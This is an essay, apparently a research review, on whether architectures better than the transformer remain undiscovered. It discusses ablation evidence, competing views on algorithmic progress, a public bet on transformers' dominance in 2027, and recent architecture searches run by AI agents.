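Attention residuals made the smaller model six points worse, whereas Moonshot reports a 1.25x gain from them in a far larger one. Hyper-connections also failed, but the shared code couldn't reproduce part of their original design. We can't tell from this test whether such methods need a larger model or different training settings, or whether they don't help.

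These two studies are better evidence about refining the transformer than about replacing it. Zhao and colleagues deliberately excluded designs that are not transformers. Fedus and colleagues included some that replaced attention with convolutions, which combine nearby tokens. These did clearly worse, but the comparison covered only one small size.

The similarity of leading models is another argument that little is left to find. Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 2, Qwen and Mistral all used much the same normalisation, position encoding, activation function and shared attention keys. Teams that reach the same answer independently may have found the best one, but these teams read each other's papers and use the same chips and software. Leading models have also since diverged. Moonshot and Alibaba have adopted hybrids, while DeepSeek and MiniMax have chosen sparse attention.

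If a much better method existed, companies spending billions of dollars on AI might be expected to have found it. Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that very profitable inventions rarely appear long after they became possible, but offers wheels on suitcases as an exception. He also argues that money and talent don't guarantee a quick discovery, citing the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize.

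### Two schools of thought

The potential gain from a new approach also depends on how quickly people use up the improvements available in an old one. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes two schools of thought. One holds that people working on a given approach quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The other holds that each approach allows a very large number of improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

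Byrnes associates the first school with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who guessed in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could nearly match the state of the art in about three years. The students would have 2017's hardware, data and general software, but none of its AI research. Byrnes mostly agrees with this school, except about entirely new approaches, which he thinks can be hard to discover.

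He thinks the record of language models only weakly supports the first school. By his count, refinements since 2018 add up to less than 10x, or roughly 20x with a more generous figure for mixture-of-experts models. The speedrun fits this too. At METR's estimate of 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, its whole 31x speedup would have taken less than three person-years, not counting the research behind the imported ideas.

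The second school can answer that the accounting is incomplete, because the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues cover innovations only up to mid-2023 and leave out many techniques in newer DeepSeek and Moonshot models. A commenter on Byrnes's post also pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two open model families from 2023 and matched their scores on one test. A large store of unpublished know-how could explain this, but so could Gopher's training data, which included about 20 times as much text from books, and nobody has separated the two effects.

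Neither school's evidence can settle whether another approach exists, because all of it comes from refining a single approach. The evidence is more relevant to what would happen after a discovery. If the first school is right, a new approach could mature within a few person-years, and large gains would have to come from new approaches because little is left to gain from the old ones. If the second school is right, the transformer may still have plenty of room for improvement, and a new approach would start with many unsolved problems while competing with an architecture that thousands of people have improved.

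### The bet on 1 January 2027

The machine-learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Manifold's play-money market on the same question, *Is attention all you need?*, stood at 64% in April 2026. A similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), stood at 98% among 19 forecasters in October 2025.

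Part of the gap may arise because hybrids spread during the six months between those figures. The word "like" also leaves a judge a lot of room for interpretation. A separate Manifold market, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, has a clearer rule. A model counts as a transformer if attention, including linear attention, moves most of the information between tokens. The table applies this rule and two alternatives to two hybrids.

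| Rule for calling a model a transformer | Kimi K3: 69 KDA layers, 24 attention layers | Nemotron 3 Nano: Mamba-2 in 85% of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing | Yes | No, unless Mamba-2 counts as linear attention |
| Full attention does most of the mixing | No | No |
| Some layers use full attention | Yes | Yes |

Under the third rule, almost any plausible leader would count, so the bet would be close to certain. Under the second rule, the bet's outcome would depend on what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use in their best models, which they don't disclose in enough detail to check.

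The result won't measure how much efficiency is left to gain. A hybrid could win the benchmarks with a 1.8x gain while a method with a 10x gain remains undiscovered. One Manifold trader stopped betting against transformers, arguing that researchers were abandoning architecture search for reinforcement learning, so a "yes" could reflect a lack of searching as much as a lack of better designs.

### Architecture search by AI agents

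AI agents could make the search much cheaper, and they have improved quickly at this kind of work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) found that agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints. By April 2026, four official speedrun records credited an AI system alongside a person. One system noticed that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate ideas that built on existing work, but it doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because recent human records look much the same.

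Larger searches have since produced new layer designs. A system called ASI-Arch, described in *ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей* (2026), ran 1,773 experiments on variants of linear attention, using about 20,000 GPU-hours. It tested around 150 designs in models with 340 million parameters, and 105 did better than existing ones. It then trained the best five at 1.3 billion parameters. The top design beat DeltaNet, the starting point, by an average of 0.97 percentage points, compared with 0.34 for the human-designed Mamba-2. The gains held on six sets of tests that the search had not used, so they don't come only from tuning to the tests used in the search. The strongest designs all ran several known kinds of processing side by side and chose between them according to the input.

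In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents running on GPT-6 Astra search for new linear attention architectures. Each agent had a briefing in a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or streaming algorithms, and kept its own notes. The agents worked through 80 rounds of proposals on models with 150 million parameters, starting from Gated DeltaNet-2, an updated version of the recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid. A scheduler gave more turns to agents whose ideas had worked, but still gave some to the others.

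Their best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to the usual matrix. The matrix returns different content for each query, while the new memory is a running vector that contributes the same information to every query. At 1.3 billion parameters and the same total FLOPs, it outperformed Gated DeltaNet-2 in language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval. The agents' different backgrounds seem to have mattered, because the search stalled early without them.

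Adding a memory is more than adjusting numerical settings, and *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that agents limited to such adjustments would offer little beyond older automatic tuning tools. But both searches stayed within the family of linear recurrent layers. Liu and colleagues fixed the depth, the width and the feed-forward network, so the agents could change only the recurrent part. They also required each design to train in less than 1.2 times the baseline's time per step, which is sensible with a limited budget but excludes anything that runs badly on current GPUs. These searches have found new combinations and small additions, none close to a tenfold gain.

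*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours improving an image model that used an unusual form of attention. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments, changing one thing at a time. One early idea produced about 80% of the accuracy gain on CIFAR-10, a small image test. The agent then got stuck for dozens of experiments and recovered after the researchers gave it access to published papers and let it change more of the code. It rediscovered several known results and overturned one standard design choice, which turned out not to suit this kind of attention.

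Safdar and Saadeldin blame most of the agent's caution on their own procedure, which had the agent undo any change that didn't immediately beat the current best model. Under that rule, an agent would discard a method after its first small run if the method started 100 times behind the transformer. They suggest setting aside compute for bold ideas and developing several designs in parallel, but haven't yet tested either.
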